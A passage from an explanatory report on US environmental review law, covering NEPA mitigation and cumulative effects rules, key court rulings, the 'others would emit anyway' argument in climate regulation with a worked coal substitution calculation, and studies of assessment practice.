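Karkkainen proposed keeping the incentive but requiring monitoring, with agencies adjusting the measures throughout a project's life. Tsuda (2021), in *Administrative Bulkheads*, assumes that officials will sometimes predict badly and proposes limiting the damage when they do. Agencies would presume that a project's effect is significant if it might harm natural systems beyond its own locality, unless they can show otherwise. That would make it harder to use an uncertain promise of mitigation to avoid a full study.

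### Mitigation rules in 2026

The 2011 guidance was never legally binding, but its main idea became so in July 2024, when the Biden administration's NEPA regulations began to require a published monitoring and compliance plan for mitigated findings. A federal judge struck down those regulations seven months later.

The Council on Environmental Quality has now withdrawn the guidance too. On 29 June 2026 it withdrew 18 memos issued between 1976 and 2024, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the Council's page for the 2011 memorandum marks it as withdrawn. The Council has said it will review the withdrawn documents and may reissue or replace some of them (Department of Energy, 2026). It had attached a summary of the Army's NEPA regulations to the 2011 memorandum as a model for other agencies, but the Army has since rescinded those regulations in favour of guidance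 for the whole Defense Department, according to Harvard's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

Each agency's own procedures now determine what it must do about mitigation, and several agencies have put those procedures into non-binding guidance. The 2020 rule, which the Council told agencies to use as a starting point, required a mitigated finding to state any enforceable requirements or commitments but did not require a monitoring plan in every case. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the Council's template for the new procedures defines mitigation without mentioning enforceable or mandatory measures. Agencies can still write mitigation promises into permits and check whether they are kept, but no government-wide NEPA rule requires them to.

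In April 2026 the Council also extended the idea to the lowest level of review. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026) explains that an agency may modify a project so that it fits an exclusion, which the firm compares to a mitigated finding. An agency creating a new exclusion may also rely on its past predictions of no significant effect. The 2010 guidance required it first to confirm through monitoring that those predictions had come true.

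## Cumulative effects review under the National Environmental Policy Act

Mitigated findings and exclusions deal with one project at a time. NEPA practice had a separate duty, called cumulative effects review, for the harm that many projects do together. An agency had to add its project's effects to everyone else's before deciding whether they were significant. The duty came mainly from the Council on Environmental Quality and the courts. Congress never stated it explicitly, so later officials and judges could narrow it without a new statute.

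### The 1978 definition

The Council's 1978 regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to the effects of "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries them out. The definition, which still had the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), recognizes that such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over a period of time.

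The regulations distinguished cumulative effects from direct and indirect effects. If an agency builds a highway, the mud that construction washes into a stream is a direct effect. Shops that open along the road five years later, and the run-off from their car parks, are indirect effects. The cumulative effect is the combined effect on the stream of all of this and the run-off from existing farms and from a housing estate that the county is about to approve.

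The definition was broad because it covered the actions of private people as well as agencies, and because "reasonably foreseeable" actions included projects that nobody had yet formally proposed. It set no threshold for the total effect, but an agency that could reasonably expect a significant total had to treat its own small project as significant too.

### The method in the 1997 handbook

Agencies worked with the definition for almost twenty years before the Council on Environmental Quality explained how to apply it. They were still facing expensive lawsuits over how far an analysis had to reach, and court rulings had given them little guidance. The Council's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a nonbinding handbook, divides the analysis into eleven steps.

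The Council's method starts from the natural resource, ecosystem or human community that might be harmed, whereas an ordinary review starts from the project. Suppose the Forest Service wants to approve a logging road beside a trout stream. Its officials first decide which resources are already under pressure from several sources and matter enough to study. The Council told officials to "count what counts" rather than write superficially about a long list of issues. The trout qualify because the road would wash sediment into water that already receives it from farms and old logging sites.

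Next, the officials set boundaries in space and time. The Council advised them to follow natural boundaries, so the study area would be the stream's catchment even where that crosses the edge of the national forest. They should widen the area until the project no longer affects the resource significantly or the effects no longer interest the people concerned. The period has to cover effects that outlast the project, as acid drainage from a mine often does. The Council thought setting boundaries was the main difficulty, since very wide boundaries make the analysis unmanageable and very narrow ones make it miss the problem.

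The officials then list the other actions that affect the trout, including irrigation, past logging and the planned houses. The list can be very long. The handbook cites a government review which found that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

Finally, the officials compare the total with what the trout can bear. If eggs start to die above a certain level of sediment, the officials need to know whether sediment from the road, farms, old logging and houses would together exceed that level. They cannot always add the effects up, because warm water and fertiliser reaching the same river can cause a worse algal bloom than the two would cause separately, while other effects partly cancel out. Where nobody knows the threshold, the Council suggested comparing the total with national, regional or community goals. If the total is too high, the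 officials should change the project and monitor the stream afterwards.

That comparison is an absolute criterion, but NEPA is a procedural law, so agencies could approve projects that failed the criterion. Many assessments did not discuss cumulative effects at all.

### Coal leases on the Great Plains

The first leading case, Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), came before the definition of cumulative effects. Environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write a single impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, where it was considering many leases. As Xuereb (2026) recounts in *The Price of Speed*, the Supreme Court refused to require one because NEPA calls for a statement on a proposal, and Interior had not proposed a plan for the whole region. The Court also reasoned that studying something the department was only contemplating would have meant speculating.

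The Court accepted that an agency must consider proposals together when they are pending before it at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. But it left the agency to decide which proposals to consider together, because that decision takes technical expertise.

The Kleppe rule therefore depends heavily on timing. If all six of the valley's factories applied in the same month, officials would have to consider all 11.4 units together. If they applied a year apart, as in the original example, no two applications would be pending at once and the rule would never apply. The 1978 definition addressed this by counting past and foreseeable actions as well as pending ones.

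### Aircraft noise over Zion National Park

In *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), the D.C. Circuit clearly explained why an agency has to consider total environmental impact. St George, a growing city in Utah, wanted to replace its airport with a new one about 25 miles from Zion National Park. The Federal Aviation Administration's environmental assessment compared the flights it expected at each airport.

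| Year | Flights at the old airport | Flights at the new airport | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46,193 | not built | |
| 2008 | 59,640 | 63,290 | 3,650 |
| 2018 | 78,490 | 79,220 | 730 |

Flights would rise by about 33,000 a year between 1998 and 2018, but the FAA attributed only 730 of them to the new airport because it expected the rest in any case. This marginal test is consistent, but its result depends entirely on the baseline, which was open to doubt. Demand was outgrowing the old airport, which had no room to expand, yet the FAA assumed the old airport could handle almost as many flights as its replacement. The judges did not decide the case on that point.

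The FAA also compared the new flights with the roughly 250 a day, unrelated to St George, that already followed established routes over or near Zion. The new airport would add six a day in 2008 and two in 2018, or about 2 per cent of the total, and the FAA concluded that its contribution was very small. But by this reasoning, the noisier the park becomes, the smaller any new airport's share will look. A percentage threshold in the valley loosens for the same reason.

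The court called the assessment perhaps "a splendid incremental analysis" but sent it back because it never considered the total aircraft noise visitors would hear. Background noise in the park was often little above 20 decibels, and a plane directly overhead could reach 45 to 65. The assessment dismissed cumulative impact in one sentence, which denied that any known factor could cause one. The judges quoted the warning in *Hanly* about the straw that breaks the camel's back. They also gave no deference to the FAA's reading of NEPA, because Congress had not put any single agency in charge of the statute. The FAA approved the airport again in August 2006, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Record of Decision Approving Construction of New St. George, Utah*.

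### Timber sales in one watershed

Klamath-Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Bureau of Land Management (2004) was about an agency's own projects, whereas most of the other noise at Zion came from airlines unconnected with the project there. The Bureau had written separate environmental assessments for timber sales in the same watershed in southern Oregon, and opponents argued that this hid the sales' combined effect.

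The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the assessments were inadequate. It gave the example of sediment in a salmon stream. One small addition may not harm the fish, but after enough of them, one more can mean that none survive. The court required quantified or detailed information about the combined effects of the sales. General statements about possible effects were not enough unless the Bureau could explain why it had nothing better.

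The ruling left agencies some freedom to divide their paperwork but made it harder to benefit from doing so. If the assessment of each of two sales must also cover the other, reviewing them separately no longer makes either sale look smaller.

### Past actions and the baseline

Another dispute was over how much history an agency had to include. The Ninth Circuit had faulted the Forest Service for giving too little detail about earlier logging, but in June 2005 the Council issued guidance that generally allowed agencies to describe the combined present effect of past actions without listing each one. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in 2008.

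The guidance makes sense for measurement. A sample of stream water already contains sediment from every past logging site, so an official can measure it without knowing when each felling took place. In the valley, the level of 90 units also includes the contribution of every factory built so far.

Past effects count in full if the official adds the new factory's 1.9 to the existing 90 and compares the total with the limit of 100. The risk is that the official will instead ask only whether 1.9 is a noticeable change from 90, which treats past effects as part of the baseline and leaves them out of the judgment. This kind of review also doesn't show how far the resource has declined, so a shifting baseline goes unnoticed. The 2005 guidance was therefore fairly harmless where a resource had a known threshold, and much less so where it had none.

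### Deleted, restored and removed

The first Trump administration explicitly repealed the 1978 definition in 2020. Under the replacement text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies were generally not supposed to consider effects that were remote in time or place or came at the end of a long causal chain. The text also excluded any effect that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". The FAA had argued that most of the flights at St George would come anyway, and this exclusion turned that reasoning into a national rule.

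The Biden administration restored the definition of cumulative effects to the national regulations in 2022. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that in February 2025 the Council advised agencies to avoid the concept when they rewrote their own procedures. The definition was removed that spring along with the rest of the national regulations.

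### The railway in the Uinta Basin

The Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County a few weeks later, on 29 May 2025. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, to carry more of the basin's waxy crude oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. The Board noted the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring, but did not analyse them fully because it had no power over either.

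Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have studied the wells and refineries, including the effect on Gulf Coast communities that already had heavy pollution. The judges reasoned that the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production, and that the Board could have refused permission if the harm outweighed the benefits.

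The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8-0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, held that NEPA requires an agency to study the "project at hand" and that it need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. An agency may therefore leave out a future oil well even if the well is foreseeable and nobody would drill it without the railway. The project's own effects still count when they occur far away, as when run-off from a building site harms fish many miles downriver.

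Under the second part of the ruling, judges should defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency may draw a "manageable line" around what it studies. The Congressional Research Service analysis *Deference Squared* (2025) notes that the majority recognised a grey area, where a project's own indirect effects are hard to separate from other projects, and told courts to defer there too.

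Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but would have decided the case on narrower grounds. She relied on a 2004 precedent, Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen, under which an agency need not study an effect it could not lawfully act on. A railway is a common carrier and has to accept legal freight, including oil, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of what its trains would carry.

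Justice Sotomayor's approach depends on an agency's legal powers, so an agency with broad authority to refuse a project could still have to study the foreseeable activities that would follow. Under Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion, the same agency could reasonably limit its study to the project itself. The majority opinion therefore restricts cumulative review more, although the parties were arguing about indirect effects.

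### What is left of cumulative review

The Congressional Research Service says the focus on the "project at hand" may depart from the traditional consideration of cumulative impacts, but that this "is not a given". The outcome probably differs for each part of the old definition.

Past and present actions are the most likely to remain part of the review, because an agency cannot predict what a project will do to a stream without describing the stream's current condition. The 250 daily flights over Zion would be part of such a description today. Future actions are much more likely to be dropped. A court would now have little ground to require the FAA to consider a second airport that another city was planning, even if everyone expected it to be built.

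Kleppe still stands, so an agency should have to consider related proposals together when they are before it at the same time. The bar on splitting one project into several also remains in principle, although Kranz and Perls warn that the ruling blurs the line between unlawful splitting and separate projects. Where one project ends is largely a factual question, on which courts will defer to the agency.

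Grand Canyon Trust is now a weaker precedent because the D.C. Circuit relied on the Council's definition, which no longer exists, and because the Supreme Court in Seven County told courts to defer to an agency's choices about how much to study. But the D.C. Circuit also wrote that even without the definition, it would struggle to see how an agency could rule out significant harm without looking at existing noise, and Hanly rested on the statute alone. Opponents of a project can still argue that the statute itself requires agencies to consider existing conditions.

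The majority and the concurrence both assumed that other authorities would examine the wells and refineries when someone applied to build them. Kranz and Perls object that most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time, so separate approvals do not necessarily produce a total. They add that the gap will grow if Congress or the agencies exempt more projects from NEPA. The objection is strong, because each of the six factories in the valley went through an approval process and nobody added up the results.

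### Appeals since the ruling

Federal appeals courts have mostly read *Seven County* as an instruction to defer to agencies. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts the NEPA appeals decided that year. The comparison below uses its figures for the months after the ruling and subtracts them from the full-year total to get the figures for the months before.

| Appeals decided in 2025 | Agency won | Agency won in part | Agency lost |
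|---|---|---|---|
| Before Seven County | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| After Seven County | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are small and the cases in the two periods differed, so the ruling may not explain the whole change. The Supreme Court has also sided with agencies in all 18 NEPA cases it has heard, including Seven County. Still, the cumulative effects cases fit the pattern.

Two of the partial losses before the ruling were about cumulative effects. In one, the Forest Service had planned forest thinning in Washington State when a wildfire burned part of the area. It moved the burned land into a second project, then assessed the first without considering their combined effects. The Ninth Circuit held that the second project was plainly foreseeable, since the Forest Service had created it. The other, in the Tenth Circuit, concerned new grazing by domestic sheep in Colorado. Domestic sheep can pass deadly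 infections to wild bighorns, and an infected animal can carry the disease from herd to herd. The Forest Service had looked at the three nearest herds but not at others in the area.

After the ruling, the Tenth Circuit considered a Bureau of Land Management plan to remove wild horses from public land. It held that NEPA did not require the Bureau to assess the extra livestock grazing that might follow, because that would be a separate project. The D.C. Circuit twice refused to make the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission study related facilities outside its control when deciding whether to approve interstate gas pipelines. The agencies lost only one case in this period, and only in part. The court faulted the agency for not explaining its choice between alternatives but upheld its cumulative analysis.

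### Interior's 2026 rule

Agencies can still study more than the courts require, so their own procedures now matter a great deal. In June 2025, soon after Seven County, the Interior Department wrote that its impact statement for a Montana coal mine expansion contained "significantly more analysis than is required" under that decision.

On 24 February 2026 the Department of the Interior published a final rule that rescinded more than 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations. The rule removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). Most of the department's NEPA policy is now in an online handbook, which it can change without the public process that a regulation requires. The department was the defendant in *Kleppe*, and its Bureau of Land Management sold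 the timber in *Klamath-Siskiyou*.

### Whether the review was worth its cost

NEPA covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year and is among the most litigated federal environmental statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Dobkin (2025) argues that lawsuits widened the scope of reviews over time, making them longer and more expensive, and asks whether NEPA, a disclosure law, has become a way to block projects.

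The argument applies especially to cumulative effects, because the duty to review them is open-ended. Every project is connected to others, and an agency cannot know in advance which omission a judge will fault, so its safest course is to include everything, even if that buries the few pages that matter. President Carter complained in the 1970s about impact statements "measured by the inch". The Surface Transportation Board wrote 3,600 pages and still lost in the D.C. Circuit, partly over industries that it did not regulate. Delay also affects useful projects. Xuereb, who defends NEPA, reports critics' figures that a full statement takes 4.5 years on average, that about 30 per cent of projects with one end up in court, and that a case lasts 23 months on average.

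In reply, Xuereb cites a study which found that opponents litigate only about one in 450 NEPA decisions and the government loses around 18 per cent of those cases. She argues that full environmental impact statements take long because agencies write them for the most complex and contentious projects. Kranz and Perls add that when NEPA badly delays a project, the cause is often too few staff and overlapping standards.

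These figures measure different things. Most of the 450 decisions are short reviews of minor actions, so the 30 per cent is a better guide to a pipeline company's prospects. But none of the figures separates the cost of cumulative analysis from the cost of the rest of the review, so they cannot show whether the cumulative analysis was worth doing.

The argument that cumulative review costs too much is persuasive about the railway, where the agency would have had to analyze oil wells and refineries that other companies might or might not build. It is much weaker when the review means combining figures or plans the agency already has. The FAA knew about the 250 daily flights over Zion, the Bureau of Land Management was planning its own timber sales, and the Forest Service had drawn the boundary between its two thinning projects.

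## Greenhouse gases and the argument that others will emit anyway

The FAA defended the St George airport partly on the grounds that its flights were a tiny share of the noise over Zion, and that most of those flights would happen even without a new airport. Companies and governments make the same two arguments about greenhouse gases, where they are harder to answer. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so almost any single source looks small compared with the total. Coal and oil are also sold in wide markets, so a buyer who loses one supplier can often find another.

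### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 a group of environmental organisations asked EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards for vehicle emissions that "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. EPA refused in 2003, and Massachusetts was among the states that took it to court. EPA argued that Massachusetts had no right to sue, because regulating new American cars could not protect the state's coast. It said those cars added too little to global warming, and rising emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any cut.

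The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that agencies, like legislatures, rarely solve large problems all at once, and that a cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. American transport produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and he considered this a meaningful contribution by any standard. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought new American cars had played only a "bit-part" in a 150-year global phenomenon, and that their link to lost coastline was too speculative.

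The majority used this reasoning only to decide who could sue. It also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA had to base any refusal to regulate them on the statute. It did not decide how large a contribution must be before EPA has to act.

### Light trucks and the Dutch target

The share argument came up under NEPA the following year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had raised its fuel economy standards for light trucks by a mile or two per gallon. In its environmental assessment, the agency concluded that the new standards would have no significant effect on the climate, reasoning that trucks would burn less fuel than under the old ones.

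In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit found the agency's environmental assessment of a fuel economy rule inadequate. It called the effect of greenhouse gas emissions on the climate "precisely the kind of cumulative impacts analysis that NEPA requires agencies to conduct", because rules that each have a small effect may together have a large one. It also held that a rule could improve on the old standard and still have a significant effect. The agency had put no monetary value on cutting carbon emissions because estimates varied too widely, but the court said the value was certainly not zero. The court let the agency prepare a better assessment first, with a full impact statement to follow if needed. The ruling carries less weight today, for the same reasons as the St George airport ruling.

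Both American courts asked only for better study or better reasons, but in 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to cut emissions. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, had sued the government for planning a cut of only about 20 per cent between 1990 and 2020, and the order required at least 25 per cent. The government argued that the Netherlands produced a very small share of the world's emissions. The court replied that people can emit only a limited amount, called the carbon budget, before warming passes a given level. Every tonne the Dutch do not emit leaves more of that budget, so "no reduction is negligible". The court also reasoned that each country must answer for its own part, since otherwise any country could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others' emissions.

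The carbon budget suits this problem because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so even the first emissions contribute to the harm. But the budget does not determine each country's share. The judges took the 25 per cent from a range that climate scientists had published for developed countries as a group, and another court could have chosen a different share for the Netherlands. The country narrowly met the target in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

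### EPA's reversal on cars

EPA issued its endangerment finding in 2009, two years after losing Massachusetts v. EPA. It concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that American vehicles contribute to the danger. EPA put the vehicles' share at 4.3 per cent of global emissions and admitted that it would normally expect a larger share when dealing with local pollution. It made the finding anyway because the contributors to a global problem would otherwise all wait for one another to act, and so all "must do their part".

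EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues that Congress never clearly authorized it to make so large a policy decision, and that the 2007 ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* did not require it to regulate. Separately, it uses climate modelling to argue that the standards are futile.

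| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea level rise avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emissions from any US vehicle | 0.013°C | 0.037°C | 1.4 cm |
| Half that reduction, close to what the 2024 standards required | 0.007°C | 0.019°C | 0.7 cm |

EPA calls these effects de minimis, meaning too small for the law to consider, because measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. That comparison shows that the effect of American cars can't be picked out of the temperature record, but not that it is harmless, because a small permanent rise adds to natural variation. EPA also estimates that halving vehicle emissions would avoid 1 per cent or less of the total projected change, so the whole American fleet accounts for about 2 per cent at most. Fifty sources of that size could cause all the projected warming, yet each would count as de minimis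 under EPA's test.

The legal arguments are stronger because they would hold even if the vehicles' share of emissions were large. EPA also reasonably argues that a small benefit may not justify a large cost, and it puts the cost of the standards in the trillions of dollars. But that is a cost-benefit argument, and EPA said it was not relying on its own formal cost-benefit analysis.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and a large group of states, cities and environmental organisations is challenging it in the D.C. Circuit. According to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, most of the challengers asked the court in July to pause the case, objecting that EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had commented on the proposal. By mid-August, the parties had not begun written arguments on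 the main issues.

### EPA's reversal on power stations

For power stations, the Act refers to sources that contribute "significantly" to dangerous pollution. EPA's *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025) proposed to find that American fossil-fuel plants do not, partly because their share of global emissions had fallen from 5.5 per cent in 2005 to about 3 per cent in 2022. Harvard EELP's *EPA’s Proposal to Eliminate Power Sector GHG Regulations* (2025) compared the agency's arguments with those that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2007. Power stations' share is much larger when measured against American emissions alone. Earthjustice, a law group that opposes the repeal, puts it at a quarter of American climate pollution in *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026).

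On 14 September 2026 EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards for power stations on the ground that carbon capture was not available at the necessary scale and pace. It kept the argument about contribution for a separate proposal, issued the same day, to repeal the remaining standards. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) argues that even ending all carbon dioxide emissions from these power stations would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* lists hearings on the proposal on 1 and 2 October. The remaining standards stay in force unless EPA makes the proposal final.

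The Justice Department has told the Supreme Court that Colorado courts should not hear the city of Boulder's climate lawsuit against oil companies, because the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. Environmental lawyers object that the government cannot argue this while also taking the new position that EPA lacks the power to regulate those gases (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*).

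### Coal leases and perfect substitution

Perfect substitution is the assumption that if one producer holds back fuel, others will supply exactly the same amount. The Bureau of Land Management relied on this assumption when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the life of mines that, according to Legal Planet's *News Flash* (2017), produce 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of American production. The Bureau concluded in its impact statement that refusing the leases would make no real difference to national emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from other mines.

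In WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management (2017), the Tenth Circuit rejected the Bureau's assumption that other mines would fully replace the coal if it did not issue the leases. This was the first federal appeals ruling on perfect substitution in coal leasing. The Bureau had not examined how much coal other mines held, how fast they could extract it or how much more it would cost. Powder River Basin coal is cheaper than most other coal, so losing it should raise the price, and some power stations would then burn less coal. Judge Briscoe wrote that the assumption would have been irrational even with better data, because it contradicted basic supply and demand. The court ordered the Bureau to revise its impact statement but did not cancel the leases.

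### How much others replace

A short calculation using two elasticities shows what the Bureau left out. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise.

Suppose a market uses 1,000 million tons of coal a year and the government refuses a lease for 10 million tons, or 1 per cent. The price rises until extra supply and lower demand close the gap. If the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, each 1 per cent rise in price increases supply by 1 per cent and cuts demand by 0.5 per cent, so the price has to rise by about 0.67 per cent. Other mines then add about 6.7 million tons and buyers use about 3.3 million tons less. In general, the share of the refused coal that other mines replace is the supply elasticity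 divided by the sum of the two elasticities. This approximation works best for small changes, and the elasticities below are only examples.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | Tons replaced (millions) | Tons no longer burned (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45% | 9.1 | 0.9 |

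Rival mines replace all of the lost output only if buyers ignore the price completely or the rivals can expand without limit at the same cost, and they replace none of it only if they cannot expand at all. Real markets are rarely at either extreme, so replacement is usually partial. Even a high rate of replacement can leave a large effect when the source is large. At the 91 per cent rate in the last row, closing mines that produce 230 million tons a year would still keep about 21 million tons a year in the ground.

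The emissions saved depend on the replacement fuel as well as the tons of coal. If power stations replace the missing coal with gas, which emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, the saving shrinks by about half. Dirtier replacement coal would also shrink it, but in the example with 6.7 million tons replaced, that coal would have to emit 50 percent more per ton to wipe out the gain, far more than the usual difference between grades of coal.

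The same calculation applies when a country burns less coal. The price falls, and buyers elsewhere burn more. The share they replace is the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. In the worked example that is 33 per cent, while other mines replaced 67 per cent of a cut in mining. In this simple model the two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a government can't consistently argue both that refusing to mine coal is pointless because others will mine it and that refusing to burn coal is pointless because others will burn it.

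Where the law fixes total emissions, other emitters can fully replace one emitter's cuts. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, when a Dutch power station closes, a Polish one can use the freed permits. The Dutch government raised this "waterbed effect" in the Urgenda case, without success. A fixed cap weakens the case for extra cuts by one country unless someone cancels the spare permits, but total emissions still cannot rise above the cap.

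### Shell's fuel sales

In 2021, the environmental group Milieudefensie won a court order requiring the oil company Shell to cut net emissions by 45 per cent between 2019 and 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The court dismissed the argument that competitors would take Shell's place. The Hague Court of Appeal gave that argument more weight when it overturned the order in November 2024.

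The appeal judges agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found that science does not yet support a particular percentage reduction for a single oil and gas company. They also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would achieve anything. Shell sells much more fuel than it extracts, so it could comply by selling less of other companies' oil and gas. Another trader would then sell the same fuel to the same customers.

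This is consistent with the coal ruling. A rival can take over a resale contract at almost no extra cost, so the supply elasticity is very high and replacement is close to complete. A mine that never opens leaves its coal in the ground, and replacing that coal costs more. The judges noted that Milieudefensie's evidence was mostly about limits on production, and they suggested that Shell's plans for new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. Their reasoning is weak where they judged the order by the least useful way of obeying it. An order limited to extraction would have avoided much of the replacement problem. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

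The burden of proof also differed. Milieudefensie had to show that the order it sought would reduce emissions, while the Bureau of Land Management had to support a claim in its own study. Either could therefore lose because of the same uncertain estimates.

### What a substitution claim has to show

Anyone who wants to excuse a contribution on the grounds that others would replace it should bear the burden of proving it, because the contribution is certain and the replacement is a forecast. They should identify who would replace the fuel, how much spare capacity those suppliers have, what it would cost and how soon they could start. The period matters because mines already working at full capacity can't expand next month but may within ten years, and by then buyers may also have changed their power stations.

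The estimate of how much of a project's emissions others would replace should be a percentage range, adjusted for how much the replacement emits. If the evidence supports replacement of 67 to 91 per cent, the project is still responsible for 9 to 33 per cent of its emissions, and these should be counted in the cumulative total with emissions from other sources.

Anyone making this claim also has to show that the replacement does not depend on the same excuse. In the valley with a limit of 100 units, each of the six factory owners could say, perhaps correctly, that another factory would take their factory's place. If the officials accept this from all six, the valley reaches 101.4 and no owner is held responsible. The same circularity threatens AI developers' clauses on competitors. The Bureau of Land Management was in an unusually poor position to make the claim because it also leases much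 of the other coal that might have filled the gap, and it could have refused those leases too.

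## What studies of cumulative effects assessment have found

Courts see only the cumulative effects reviews that somebody challenges. To learn about the rest, researchers have read a few hundred assessments from the United States, Canada and Britain, and their findings are mostly unfavorable. The researchers assessed different things, though. Anyone can check whether a document mentions cumulative effects, but judging whether the analysis is sound takes expertise. Finding out whether the analysis changed the decision, or the state of the affected river or herd, requires estimating what would have happened without it, and very few researchers have tried.

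### Assessments that leave the subject out

The oldest evidence comes from American environmental assessments. *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, a mid-1990s study by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Miami University in Ohio, reviewed 89 of these documents and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. Eight of the 35 stated without evidence that there were none, and five more identified a possible cumulative impact but called it insignificant without analysis. Eighteen listed other actions that might add to the project's effects, but only similar ones, usually within the agency's own area of work. An assessment done this way would count the other logging sites above a trout stream but leave out the farms.

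*Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reports much the same result from 30 assessments of various kinds of project, of which 14 used the term "cumulative impacts". Those 14 typically discussed the effects in general terms and did not set clear limits on the area or period covered. For the other 16, it is unclear whether the agency overlooked cumulative effects or looked for them and found none worth reporting. Burris and colleagues suggested that agencies record such a finding so that readers can tell it from an oversight.

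Full impact statements were somewhat better. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, a 1997 University of Oklahoma review of 33 statements, found improvement since 1990 but also continuing gaps. Since full statements are rare, the improvement reached few projects.

All three reviews came too early to show any effect of the Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 handbook. In *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026) reviewed more recent Bureau of Land Management decisions, completed before 2020 in Alaska and Colorado. By then the Bureau's officials frequently considered cumulative effects, but they rarely cited sources or explained their methods and scope. Rutherford and colleagues also reviewed lawsuits and administrative appeals that ended between 2010 and 2020, and found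 that opponents' complaints about cumulative effects focused on missing analysis. It is easier to prove that a section is missing than that it is bad, which may be why the sections became common before the methods did. The old and new samples come from different agencies, so comparing them can't measure the trend precisely.

The same gap between law and practice exists elsewhere. At least 180 countries require some form of environmental impact assessment. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, found provisions on cumulative effects in the national laws of 113 countries. They concluded that poor implementation leaves much of those laws' potential unused.

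### Assessments that add up too little

Canada has required cumulative effects assessment in its federal reviews since 1995. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig, two Canadian specialists with about twenty years' experience of the subject, concluded that the practice was doing more harm than good. They worried, among other things, that people might trust it to protect a fish stock or a forest when it did not. They drew on that experience and did not review a sample of cases, so the article is useful mainly for its reasoning. The formal review they cite, by Baxter, Ross and Spaling (2001), covered 12 Canadian assessments and found weak analysis and follow-up.

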